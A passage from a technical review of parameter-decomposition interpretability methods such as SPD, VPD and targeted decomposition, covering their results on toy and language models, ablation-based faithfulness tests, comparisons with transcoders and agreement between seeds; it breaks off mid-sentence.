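Each input is a random sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 128. A special token s appears at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token m that followed the first s. It does this in two steps, which together are called an induction circuit. The first layer copies information from s to the position of m, marking m as the token after s. The second layer uses that mark to find m and copies it to the position of the final s.

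SPD needed changes before it could handle sequences. Its tiny importance networks process one position at a time, so in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" they could not give the second "bank" a higher importance than the first. Christensen and Smith put a small attention network in front of them to supply context. They also added a loss that uses the importances directly as masks, because random masks gave a noisy training signal.

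SPD found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix, active mostly at the positions that the two-step circuit requires. The second value matrix had 11, with about five active at m. Christensen and Smith think it needs several to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The task therefore determines which positions should communicate, but not how many subcomponents that matrix should have.

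The reported output error of 0.0001 is weaker evidence than it looks because it was measured using the importances as masks, which training had directly optimized. VPD's developers later warned that near-perfect reconstruction is trivial in that case. The first layer's attention pattern also differed from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This difference is probably harmless, since only m's attention matters in the first layer, but it shows that a decomposition can closely match a model's output without matching everything inside the model.

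Christensen and Smith then turned to GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model. They decomposed only what the model uses on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most subcomponents are not needed, and training can use them to build a new, smaller circuit in place of the original one. To discourage this, they masked random subsets of the decomposed layers so that no subcomponent could depend on the others being present. VPD's random subsets of matrices work in much the same way.

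The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents in total. Two in the first layer's MLP were active only on Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods", and suppressing their directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. Nobody knows how GPT-2-small stores these facts, so there was no known mechanism to check the decomposition against.

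The count of 96 also understates what the model uses, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still works and attends equally to every position. Christensen and Smith therefore advise against comparing their count with those of pruning methods.

### A whole language model

The target model in the VPD paper is a transformer with four layers, each with six attention heads and 3,072 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. The model has 67 million parameters, and they decomposed the 24 matrices that hold the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were alive at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth.

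| Layer | Subcomponents provided | Alive | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

An L0 of 205 is about 2 per cent of the living subcomponents, or an average of 8.5 for each of the 24 matrices. Each matrix can have a rank of up to 768, so the decomposition simplifies them a great deal. The 205 subcomponents together contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, under 3 per cent of the number in the decomposed weights.

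The run's developers recommend providing twice as many subcomponents as the model uses, but they provided 3.9 times as many overall and more than 11 times as many in layer 1. Either the advice is stricter than necessary, or a better allocation would have improved the result.

To measure how well the parts reproduce the model, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the Delta remainders, applied various masks and recorded the cross-entropy loss on new text. This loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

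| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random (stochastic) masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents scaled by their importances | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

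The last column shows how much training the original model had completed when it first reached each loss. Its loss fell steadily over 100,000 training steps and reached 2.99 after 9.4 per cent of them, so the model with subcomponents scaled by their importances predicts text about as well as the original did at step 9,400.

These percentages make small differences in loss look large because the loss falls very slowly late in training. An increase from 2.71 to 2.72 lowers the percentage by 18 points. At a loss of 2.84, the correct token gets about 12 per cent less probability than in the original model, as a geometric average, and at 2.99 it gets about 24 per cent less.

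The rows also test different things. Running every subcomponent at full strength only checks that they sum to the weights. Random masks leave an idle subcomponent at half strength on average, so it can still contribute. The relevant loss for explaining the model by its active subcomponents alone is 2.94, obtained by deleting all the others. By that measure, the 205 active subcomponents capture much of the model's behaviour but leave out a good deal of what it learned after the first eighth of its training.

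Few other methods report this figure. Bushnaq and colleagues found one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD did about as well or better while replacing every layer, but on a far smaller model, and the comparison assumes that both models were trained with about the same compute efficiency.

The comparison with transcoders on the same model is more informative. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD had a lower loss than transcoders at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. But the transcoders had been trained to imitate each layer separately, while VPD had been trained on the final output. Once the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD no longer beat them in every comparison, though it held up better on objectives it had not been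 trained on.

### Faults that appeared only in language models

SPD's random masks were enough to find the expected parts in many toy models. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried them on language models, they found "several pathologies that we missed". The most important was that random ablations could leave the output intact while deliberately chosen ones broke it. They had not appreciated how much this mattered when working on toy models. VPD searches for harmful masks to address this problem.

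A method can recover every known mechanism in a small network and still have a serious fault that the network is too simple to reveal. This weakens the argument that success on toy models will carry over to language models. Bushnaq and colleagues expect more "unforeseen pathologies" in larger models.

They also decomposed a two-layer transformer trained on SimpleStories, a collection of short stories, and found its components and circuits cleaner than those of the four-layer model. This may be because the model has fewer layers, but the stories are also much less varied than the Pile, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

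### Decomposing only what certain inputs use

Targeted parameter decomposition, the method of *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, recovers only the parts that process the user's target inputs.

Running SPD on only the target inputs, as Christensen and Smith did, leaves much of the decomposition undetermined. For example, when feature 2 is the only input to the pentagon network with an identity matrix in the middle, a subcomponent of the first matrix must have the right values in column 2. Its other columns can hold any values because they are always multiplied by zero. Removing that subcomponent would then affect the other four features unpredictably.

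Targeted decomposition therefore alternates between target inputs, where the adversarial search can remove the Delta remainders, and ordinary training text, where Delta stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of input. The loss is lowest when mechanisms that the target inputs never use stay in Delta, which has no importance penalty. The loss also penalizes subcomponents that interfere with ordinary text.

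*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* first tested its method on problems with known answers. In the 100-function network, with three features as the target, the method recovered exactly three mechanisms in the input matrix. This took about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition, and as few as five subcomponents per matrix were enough.

A limitation of the method is that the parts it finds depend on the inputs the user chooses. In the pentagon network, it found only the rank-one slice of the identity matrix that passes feature 2 through when feature 2 was the only target, but it found the whole matrix when the target was three features. A narrow choice of inputs can therefore return a fragment of a larger mechanism.

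The same thing happens on a bigger scale in the four-layer language model from the VPD paper. Its developers' full decomposition uses 1,708 subcomponents on the two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with the standard abbreviations "np" and "pd". Targeted decomposition on these prompts found only 77. If two parts are always active together in a fixed proportion on the target inputs, nothing prevents the method from merging them, even if other text would keep them apart. (The figure of 1,708 is also a reminder that 205 is an average. The prompts have six tokens between them, so they use at least 285 subcomponents per position.)

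This model has no known correct decomposition to compare against, but decompositions on overlapping targets should agree. Of the 77 subcomponents in the decomposition on both prompts together, 69 had a strong match in a decomposition on one prompt alone. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 matched only the pandas one, and 32 appeared to serve both prompts.

A broader experiment targeted all CSS code, the language that styles web pages. It produced 1,638 subcomponents and used about 7 per cent of the compute of the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested the divergence was 2 or more, and on English the reduced model mostly predicted "the". Some subcomponents were specific to CSS, such as one for indentation that was inactive on indentation in Python.

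The largest model in this work has 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, about the size of GPT-2-small. Targeted decomposition on the numpy and pandas prompts found 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to one prompt erased its completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. A decomposition trained on the target prompts alone reproduced them correctly, but removing any of its subcomponents badly damaged predictions on other text.

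In a harder test, the experimenters swapped the write vectors of subcomponents specific to each prompt. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", which the training had not optimized for. They tried only two pairs of subcomponents, so they did not select this result from many attempts. The result is good evidence that these subcomponents carry the association between each library and its alias, although short memorized phrases are an easy case.

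Moving from four layers to 12 required some retuning even for the same two prompts. The learning rate went up fivefold, the batch size halved, and the adversarial loss started after 20 per cent of training instead of 80. Targeted decomposition may also miss mechanisms when several in a model do the same job, since Delta can absorb the redundant ones.

### Larger models and other routes

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues moved to larger models, training VPD and their own method on one matrix each from GPT-2-small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. To score each component, they showed a language model four passages on which the component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

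| Method | GPT-2-small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD with a loss on the matrix's own output | 43% | 25% | 24% |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were recognized no better than chance. This is the most direct evidence against VPD's readiness for large models, but the result may partly reflect the settings. Cao and colleagues used the same VPD loss weights for all three models, although VPD's developers say that the importance weight and both learning rates usually need extensive tuning. The importance weight was also a twentieth of the published value, but the two values are hard to compare because the published run decomposed 24 matrices together.

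Cao and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They tested a version of VPD that adjusts the sparsity penalty automatically, and they also raised the threshold for counting a component as active. Neither change altered their conclusion. They did not report a sweep of the learning rates.

Cao and colleagues explain this by saying that VPD's training signal fades as it passes back from the final output through many layers. The results fit this explanation only loosely. The GPT-2-small matrix is in the first of 12 layers and the Gemma matrix is in the middle of 26, so the signal passes through a similar number of layers in both, yet VPD did much worse on Gemma. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output, which should fix the problem, raised the scores only slightly. On Qwen it also increased the overlap between the components' active tokens from 0.18 to 0.24, although they describe the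 components as more diverse in all three models.

Their own method scales better partly because it drops the losses on the sum of the weights and on ablations. They applied it to all 72 matrices of GPT-2-small, using 442,368 components in total. An average of 32 were active per matrix, nearly four times the 8.5 for VPD on a smaller model.

Decompositions of GPT-2-small can be partly checked against earlier research, which identified the attention heads the model uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Cao and colleagues found components for several of the known steps, including one that detects repeated names. Removing a pair of query and key components from the weights suppressed the attention pattern that stops the model from repeating "John". However, some components were coarser than the known steps, and others remained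 only partly understood.

A different route starts from gradients. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, proposed a method that they call L3D. It takes an input, picks another input's output at random as a reference, and measures the distance D between the two outputs. It then computes the gradient of D with respect to all the weights, which shows how small changes to the weights would move the first output towards or away from the reference. L3D learns a set of directions in weight space so that a few of them can rebuild each gradient:

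∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D

V_in measures how much of each learned direction the gradient contains, Λ keeps only the largest of these amounts, and V_out turns them back into a gradient. As in APD, the user has to choose how many to keep.

On the pentagon network, L3D found five directions, one for each feature, all nearly parallel to the true directions. The rebuilt gradients still had a 19 per cent error, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are present. They also designed harder toy models in which circuits share weights. They then applied L3D to a real transformer and an image-recognition network, but describe those results as preliminary.

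L3D's directions show which changes to the weights affect which inputs, but they need not add up to the network's weights. L3D shares a weakness with APD's attributions because both rely on gradients, which describe the effects of only small changes to the weights. Chrisman and colleagues note that moving along one of L3D's directions switched off a computation in the pentagon network, but that this is less straightforward in more complex networks.

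### Whether the approach is ready to scale

VPD's developers announced that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" to models that people care about. Their paper is more cautious. It calls the 67-million-parameter model small and lists the adversarial search and the importance function among the things to improve. About two months later, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, which Lee Sharkey co-wrote, described scaling up full decomposition as "a costly and risky endeavor" with no ground truth to guide the engineering.

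Decomposing the four-layer model took roughly four times as much compute as training it, as estimated with the counting rules in that paper. Training took 100,000 steps of 1,024 texts with 512 positions each, or 52 billion positions, at about 0.42 billion arithmetic operations per position. The decomposition processed only 13 billion positions but needed about 7.4 billion operations for each: 3.3 billion for the importance network, 3.9 billion for the four passes through the masked model, and the rest for running the original model.

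It is unknown whether that ratio would hold for larger models. Fewer training steps might be enough, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a bigger importance network and deeper ones to need more adversarial steps. In the four-layer model, each extra adversarial step would add about one billion operations per position. If the ratio stayed close to its present value, few organisations could afford to decompose a leading model. The CSS experiment, by contrast, used only about a third as much compute as training its target.

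Some problems would remain even with more compute. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one circuits that the model uses at every position. Their sum has rank two and can be split into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, as the two-by-two identity matrix can. Both pieces are always important in every split, so VPD's losses do little to favor the true circuits.

VPD can find a mechanism that is active almost everywhere. In the four-layer model, it found a query and a key subcomponent that make each position attend to the previous one. But its developers expect it to have trouble when many circuits in the same layer are active on every token. The problem is more manageable if the circuits are sometimes inactive, as long as they are not always active at the same times.

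The evidence supports using VPD on small transformers and targeted decomposition on somewhat larger ones. It does not yet show that the published recipe works on models with billions of parameters, and the one published attempt had poor results with little tuning. A fairer test would apply the recipe to models trained on the same text that differ only in depth, then to models that differ only in width, with the same amount of tuning for each model. That would show whether the failures on Gemma and Qwen came from size, depth or settings.

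## Testing by ablation when the answer is unknown

The correct decomposition of a language model is unknown, so researchers test a proposed one by removing parts and checking whether the output changes. The simplest test keeps only the subcomponents marked important on an input and removes everything else. If the output is then wrong, the decomposition has missed something or contains parts that the network does not use. A correct output is weaker evidence than it seems, because good reconstruction is, according to Bushnaq and colleagues, necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

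### The lookup table

Their counterexample is a lookup table, which has one made-up component for each training example, plus a remainder. Each made-up component has a causal importance of 1 on its own example, where it reproduces the original output exactly, and 0 on every other input. The remainder's importance is always 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but anyone could make up these components from the network's outputs alone, so they reveal nothing about how the network works and are useless on new inputs.

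A small example shows where the lookup table fails. Suppose the network is just the two-by-two identity matrix, and the training data consist of two inputs of length 1, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The made-up components are θ₁ = x₁x₁ᵀ and θ₂ = x₂x₂ᵀ, each of which returns its own input unchanged. The remainder is I − θ₁ − θ₂. On x₁, only θ₁ counts as important, so the output should stay at (1, 0) whatever happens to the other two:

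| Parts kept on x₁ | Output |
|---|---|
| θ₁ only | (1, 0) |
| θ₁, θ₂ and the remainder | (1, 0) |
| θ₁ and θ₂ | (1.36, 0.48) |
| θ₁ and the remainder | (0.64, −0.48) |

The lookup table works when both idle parts are removed or both are kept, but fails when only one is removed. If θ₂ is the one kept, the output is too long and points in the wrong direction. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same failure whenever a method splits one general mechanism into many specialized pieces and marks only one of them as important at a time.

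Random masks on the two idle parts give an average squared error of 0.06 here, and the worst combination gives 0.36. Marking all three parts as important on x₁ would remove the error, but two perpendicular rank-one pieces can do the same job, so the lookup table would no longer be the more minimal decomposition. VPD also doesn't allow this marking, because it fixes the remainder's importance at zero.

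The realistic risk is a partial lookup table, where a general mechanism breaks into narrow pieces that each handle some of the inputs. A full lookup table would not fit into VPD's 38,912 subcomponents, because the training run covered 13 billion text positions.

Requiring every combination of ablations to work also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the parts in set S₁ are important on x₁ and those in S₂ are important on x₂. If researchers keep both sets and remove everything else, the output on x₁ should not change, because the extra parts from S₂ are idle there and leaving some idle parts on is a permitted ablation. The same holds for x₂. In principle, researchers could keep merging explanations of single inputs until they had explained a whole behaviour, and eventually the whole model. With the lookup table, the first merger fails, giving (1.36, 0.48) on x₁.

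Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their language model decomposition is robust enough for this. The CSS-only model keeps the same subcomponents switched on for all CSS code and stays fairly close to the original model, which is some evidence that large mergers can work approximately.

### Six parts or 150

The VPD paper's clearest example of a misleading ablation test uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Even simple prompts activate hundreds of subcomponents, most of which have nothing to do with this one word. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this prompt alone, rewarding a high probability on "her" and penalizing the number of parts kept. They did this with three kinds of masks and then tested the resulting graphs, which are sets of subcomponents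 and the connections between them:

| Masks used to find the graph | Parts | "her", importances as masks | "her", random masks | "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part graph seems to have captured a real mechanism. Four of its subcomponents use attention in layer 3 to move the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely. The graph also works on a sentence it was not fitted to, "The lady lost her crown", where it again gives "her" a probability of 0.895, although this falls to 0.275 under random masks.

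Adversarial masks are found by searching for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly idle parts. Under these masks, the probability of "her" on the original sentence drops to almost zero. Six parts are enough to produce "her" when everything else is off, but they cannot suppress the pathways that favour other words when some of those pathways are on. The remaining parts must therefore suppress these pathways in the full model, so they are not idle.

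The six-part graph's probability of 0.895 was already a warning sign. It is well above the target model's 0.586, and removing parts that do nothing should not raise the probability. But this sign is not conclusive, because the 150-part graph gives 1.000 when its importances are used as masks. Both graphs came from a loss that falls whenever the probability of "her" rises, even beyond the target model's own value. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an alternative loss that matches the model's whole distribution over next words, which seems a better choice for explaining why the model gives "her" a probability of only 59 per cent.

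The 150-part graph is incomplete too. It gives a probability of 0.443 under adversarial masks, which is still below the target model's, and the search for those masks took only four steps, the same number as the search used to find the graph. The result for "The prince lost his crown" is similar. The target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, and a 160-part graph gives it 0.383 under adversarial masks. This graph shares 95 subcomponents with the "princess" graph at the same positions, but not the ones that carry femaleness.

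A search on a single prompt may be too strict a test, because it can fit its masks to accidental interference on that prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to limit this by restricting the search to subcomponents that the original decomposition had marked as active on the prompt and giving the rest random masks. Some of this overfitting may remain, so 150 parts could be too many, even though six is too few.

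The second case study gives evidence that doesn't depend on an adversarial search. On the prompt "< u , v >", the target model predicts the closing bracket after "v" with probability 0.547. Removing the layer 1 attention output subcomponents at that position from the target model lowers the probability to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. Removing them from a 158-part graph lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks. But with the importances as masks, the graph still predicts the bracket with probability of about 1.000 after the same removal. Someone relying on those masks would wrongly conclude that layer 1 attention is irrelevant to this prediction.

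### Circuits found by other methods

In most interpretability research, a circuit is a subset of a model's neurons, attention heads or other units that accounts for some behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that any circuit found by masking without an adversarial search probably has the same fault as the six-part graph, which would include a large share of published circuits. Their evidence comes from a few prompts on one small model, so it justifies retesting those circuits but does not prove them wrong.

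*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common test, which sets every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and computes:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is average performance on the task, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. If m is the average probability of "her" and m(∅) is close to zero, the six-part graph scores 0.895 / 0.586, or about 1.5. Anyone who only checks that the score is at least 1 would accept this graph.

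Researchers who don't use parameter decomposition have found related problems. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. They conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example. Circuits scored well more easily under activation patching, which swaps in activations from another input, than under mean ablation, but the circuits found with patching were unsatisfying on inspection. The circuits that passed mean ablation still fell short under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference.

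Because VPD removes weights, it avoids one of these choices: which activations to substitute for the missing ones. But Miller and colleagues' point still applies, because the result of testing a VPD graph depends on whether there was a search and how strong it was.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that a good average faithfulness score can hide circuits that fail on individual inputs. It cites a 2024 finding by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that circuits generalize poorly to inputs chosen to break them. VPD's adversarial loss is an average too, so a divergence of 0.83 could mean moderate damage at every position, or a divergence of 10 at one position in twelve and none at the others. Reporting a high percentile would distinguish the two. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reports the 99th percentile of its ablations' side effects over more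 than 100,000 tokens.

### Training without the adversarial loss

To test what the adversarial loss contributes, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the language model run without it, with the rest of the training configuration unchanged. The version with the adversarial loss predicted text much better when the sources were small, that is, when the masks removed idle subcomponents almost completely.

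Random masks hardly ever test the most obvious ablation, which is deleting everything marked idle. Each source is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that 100 of them are all below 0.1 is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A decomposition trained only on random masks can therefore do badly on this ablation. The adversarial search can push many sources towards zero together whenever this does damage.

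Bushnaq and colleagues also report that without the adversarial loss, a search could find masks with "worse-than-random" reconstruction. This result alone does not distinguish decompositions trained with and without that loss, because a long enough search also breaks the published decomposition, which was trained with it. The control run is better evidence, but it is only a single run. It also measures robustness to ablation, which the adversarial loss trains for, and does not test whether the parts are closer to the model's real mechanisms.

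### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the published decomposition with searches of increasing length on a batch of 128 texts, each 512 tokens long. The last column below converts the divergence into the share of its original probability that a word keeps, as a geometric average weighted by the original model's predictions:

| Search steps | Divergence from the target model | Probability kept |
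|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | practically none |
| 320 | 40.2 | practically none |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of only about 8. After 160 steps, the ablated model is far worse than that because it gives high probability to the wrong words. The search removed only parts that the decomposition had marked as at least partly unimportant. After 20 steps, the ablated model's text is not complete nonsense.

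Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that much higher robustness is achievable. They also call their search relatively primitive. A better search might do the same damage in fewer steps, so surviving 20 steps depends on the search used as well as on the decomposition.

Complete robustness is probably the wrong goal. A search that tailors its masks to each input can make harmless interference add up, so even a correct decomposition would fail the test.

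This is why VPD's evaluation shares the masks across a whole batch. To see what sharing changes, take 100 idle subcomponents that each add either +1 or −1 to an output, about half of them positive on any input. There are two cases:

| Sign of each contribution | Worst change, separate masks for each input | Worst typical change, one mask for many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same on every input | about 50 | about 50 |
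| Varies at random between inputs | about 50 | about 10 |

If the signs are always the same, one mask that removes all the negative contributions does full damage on every input, so sharing masks does not hide this systematic flaw. If the signs vary at random, a mask that removes the negative contributions on one input removes a mixture on the next. A shared mask then does the most damage by removing all 100 contributions, which typically changes the output by √100 = 10, the normal size of the interference.

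Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of erasing a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that are important only in biology texts. The mask for this edit is very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated input, and if it did, only the output on that input would be harmed. A systematic flaw, however, could ruin the edited model's outputs on many inputs.

Sharing masks across positions reduces the number of sources in this batch from about 2.6 billion to 38,936, one for each subcomponent and each Delta remainder. That is still a lot for a batch of 65,536 positions, so a long search may partly overfit to its batch. Applying masks found on one batch to another would test this. If the damage carries over, the decomposition has a systematic flaw, and if most of it disappears, the search was fitting noise. The result would help to interpret the very large divergences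 at 160 and 320 steps.

The test can also be too strict when several subcomponents form one mechanism. If two rank-one subcomponents belong together, the search may remove one and keep the other, which nobody would want to do after grouping them into one component. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this matters in practice.

Nobody has established how many steps a decomposition should survive, how many inputs should share a mask, or what divergence is acceptable. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer and suggest basing the standard on the ablations that people will realistically perform and the inputs they care about. This is sensible, but a decomposition could then be good enough for erasing one fact and too fragile for combining explanations of the whole model. Researchers who report adversarial robustness should therefore state the intended use,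 the step size, the batch size and how the masks were shared. They should also give the whole curve of divergence against number of steps, because a single value at 20 steps is not very informative.

Some researchers do not accept that training should require robustness to every combination of ablations. Cao and colleagues left out the ablation losses and keep each component fully on or fully off at each token, so their training tests only the removal of all inactive components together. Their components were easier to interpret than VPD's, but the lookup table shows why good reconstruction and readable components cannot replace testing other combinations. Users of such a method should run random and adversarial ablations after training, because the training does not ensure that the components are robust to them.

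### Transcoders under different protocols

VPD's ablation results can also be compared with those of transcoders, since both methods replace a model's computation with a small number of active parts. In the first comparison by Bushnaq and colleagues, VPD outperformed both layer-by-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several layers.

For the fairer comparison, they trained new transcoders on the model's final output, as they had done with VPD. Unlike training each layer on its own target, this requires deciding what input the second transcoder should receive after the first has made an error.

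They used three protocols. In the clean-input protocol, every transcoder receives the activations of the original model. In the error-propagating protocol, it receives activations that include the errors of earlier replacements. In the single-layer protocol, only one layer is replaced at a time. If a transcoder reproduced its layer exactly, all three would give similar results. The increases in prediction loss were:

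| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors propagating |
| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Transcoders, single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four layers replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders win when the test matches their training. With clean inputs, those with 16 active units per layer had an increase of 0.23, against about 0.42 for VPD, and those with 32 did better still. When the protocol changed, transcoders trained on clean or error-laden inputs became far worse than VPD, whose increase stayed in the same range under all three. (These increases are not comparable with the loss of the whole decomposed model. Keeping all subcomponents with nonzero importance raised that loss by only 0.23, even with the attention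 layers decomposed as well.)

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the transcoders' failures to compensation. A transcoder trained with errors propagating learns to correct the mistakes of earlier transcoders as well as to imitate its own layer. When those mistakes are absent, the corrections introduce errors. This is strong evidence that a replacement can reach a low loss under one protocol without computing the same thing as the layer.

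The comparison is weaker evidence that VPD's parts are faithful, because VPD's training was broader. Its random subsets of masked matrices include situations much like all three protocols, while each transcoder trained under only one. A fairer comparison would use a transcoder trained with random subsets of layers replaced. VPD also trained on 13 billion tokens, about 26 times the 500 million used for each transcoder, although it had to decompose the attention layers too.

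VPD has one advantage that doesn't come from the training schedule. Its masked model keeps the original network's architecture and nonlinearities, whereas a transcoder is freer to compensate in ways the original network could not.

### Two mechanisms that do the same job

Every test so far removes parts marked unimportant. None of them can detect when the decomposition has wrongly marked a working mechanism as unimportant because another mechanism does the same job.

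Suppose a softmax chooses between two words, and mechanisms A and B each add 10 points to the score of the correct one. With both mechanisms, the correct word leads by 20 points and has a probability of almost exactly 1. With A alone, it leads by 10 points and has a probability of 0.99995. Marking B as unimportant therefore leaves one fewer mechanism to count and barely changes the output. Removing any fraction of B keeps the lead between 10 and 20 points, so the decomposition would pass even a perfect adversarial search, although it omits half of the explanation. If someone then removes A to erase the fact, the model will still predict the correct word because B remains.

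An appendix to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* proposes a test for this. The test removes an important subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model containing only the active subcomponents. If an inactive part can do the same job, the removal should do less damage in the full model. In the example, removing A from the full model leaves B in place and causes a divergence of 0.00005. Removing A from the reduced model lowers the probability to 0.5, a divergence of 0.69. The test flags a subcomponent if the divergence rises by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one, so it would flag A.

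The test works only when the hidden mechanism compensates almost completely. If B added 1 point instead of 10, removing A from the full model would lower the probability to 0.73 and cause a divergence of 0.31, which is above the limit, so the test would miss B. The limit exists because once an ablation severely disrupts the full model, the resulting divergence is no longer comparable with that of the reduced model. Because of this limit, only a small fraction of subcomponents can be tested.

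As a positive control, the experimenters trained a toy transformer with two attention layers to copy a number. During training, they randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each had to learn the whole task. The decomposition missed many attention subcomponents, and the test flagged many subcomponents as having a duplicate in the Delta remainders. This confirms that minimality can hide a mechanism and that the test can detect when this happens.

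The test showed no clear sign of missing mechanisms in the 12-layer model's decomposition on the numpy and pandas prompts. For the CSS decomposition, there was preliminary evidence that some redundant mechanisms had ended up in the remainders. The same paper says that nobody has addressed the problem for full decompositions either.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a second measure, completeness, that could help here. Completeness tests whether removing the circuit from the full model eliminates the behaviour as thoroughly as ablating everything would. A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0. In the example with A and B, a circuit containing only A would score close to 1, because B would still produce the answer. The numpy and pandas ablations passed a similar check, because removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion.

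A completeness test is harder to interpret if the circuit includes parts the model needs for everything. In the bracket example, one attention output subcomponent in layer 3 probably does little more than set the typical size of the activations, but removing it essentially destroys the prediction. The test should leave such parts in place, because removing them would break the behaviour whether or not a duplicate exists.

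## Comparing decompositions across seeds and sizes

Ablation tests examine one decomposition at a time. Another check that doesn't require a known correct answer is to run VPD again with more subcomponents or a different seed, which sets the random numbers training starts from. If VPD finds parts that belong to the network, each run should find the same parts. If the parts change, something other than the network helped determine them.

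Agreement between runs is, on its own, only weak evidence that a decomposition has found mechanisms. Singular value decomposition returns the same components of a typical matrix every time, but that doesn't show that the components are mechanisms. Disagreement is more informative, although it can have several causes.

### Agreement between seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their four-layer language model with different seeds and compared the results using MMCS, which here averages each subcomponent's best match in another run. They did the same for transcoders, and for VPD subcomponents before any training:

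| What they compared | MMCS between seeds | MMCS before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write vectors (U) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read vectors (V) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 | – |
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61 | – |
| Transcoders trained end to end | 0.44 | – |
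| Cross-layer transcoders trained end to end | 0.35 | – |

The score for whole subcomponents is lower because the cosine of two outer products is the product of their two cosines. Multiplying the matrices U₁V₁ᵀ and U₂V₂ᵀ entry by entry and adding up the results gives (U₁ · U₂)(V₁ · V₂). The length of each matrix is the length of its U times the length of its V, so

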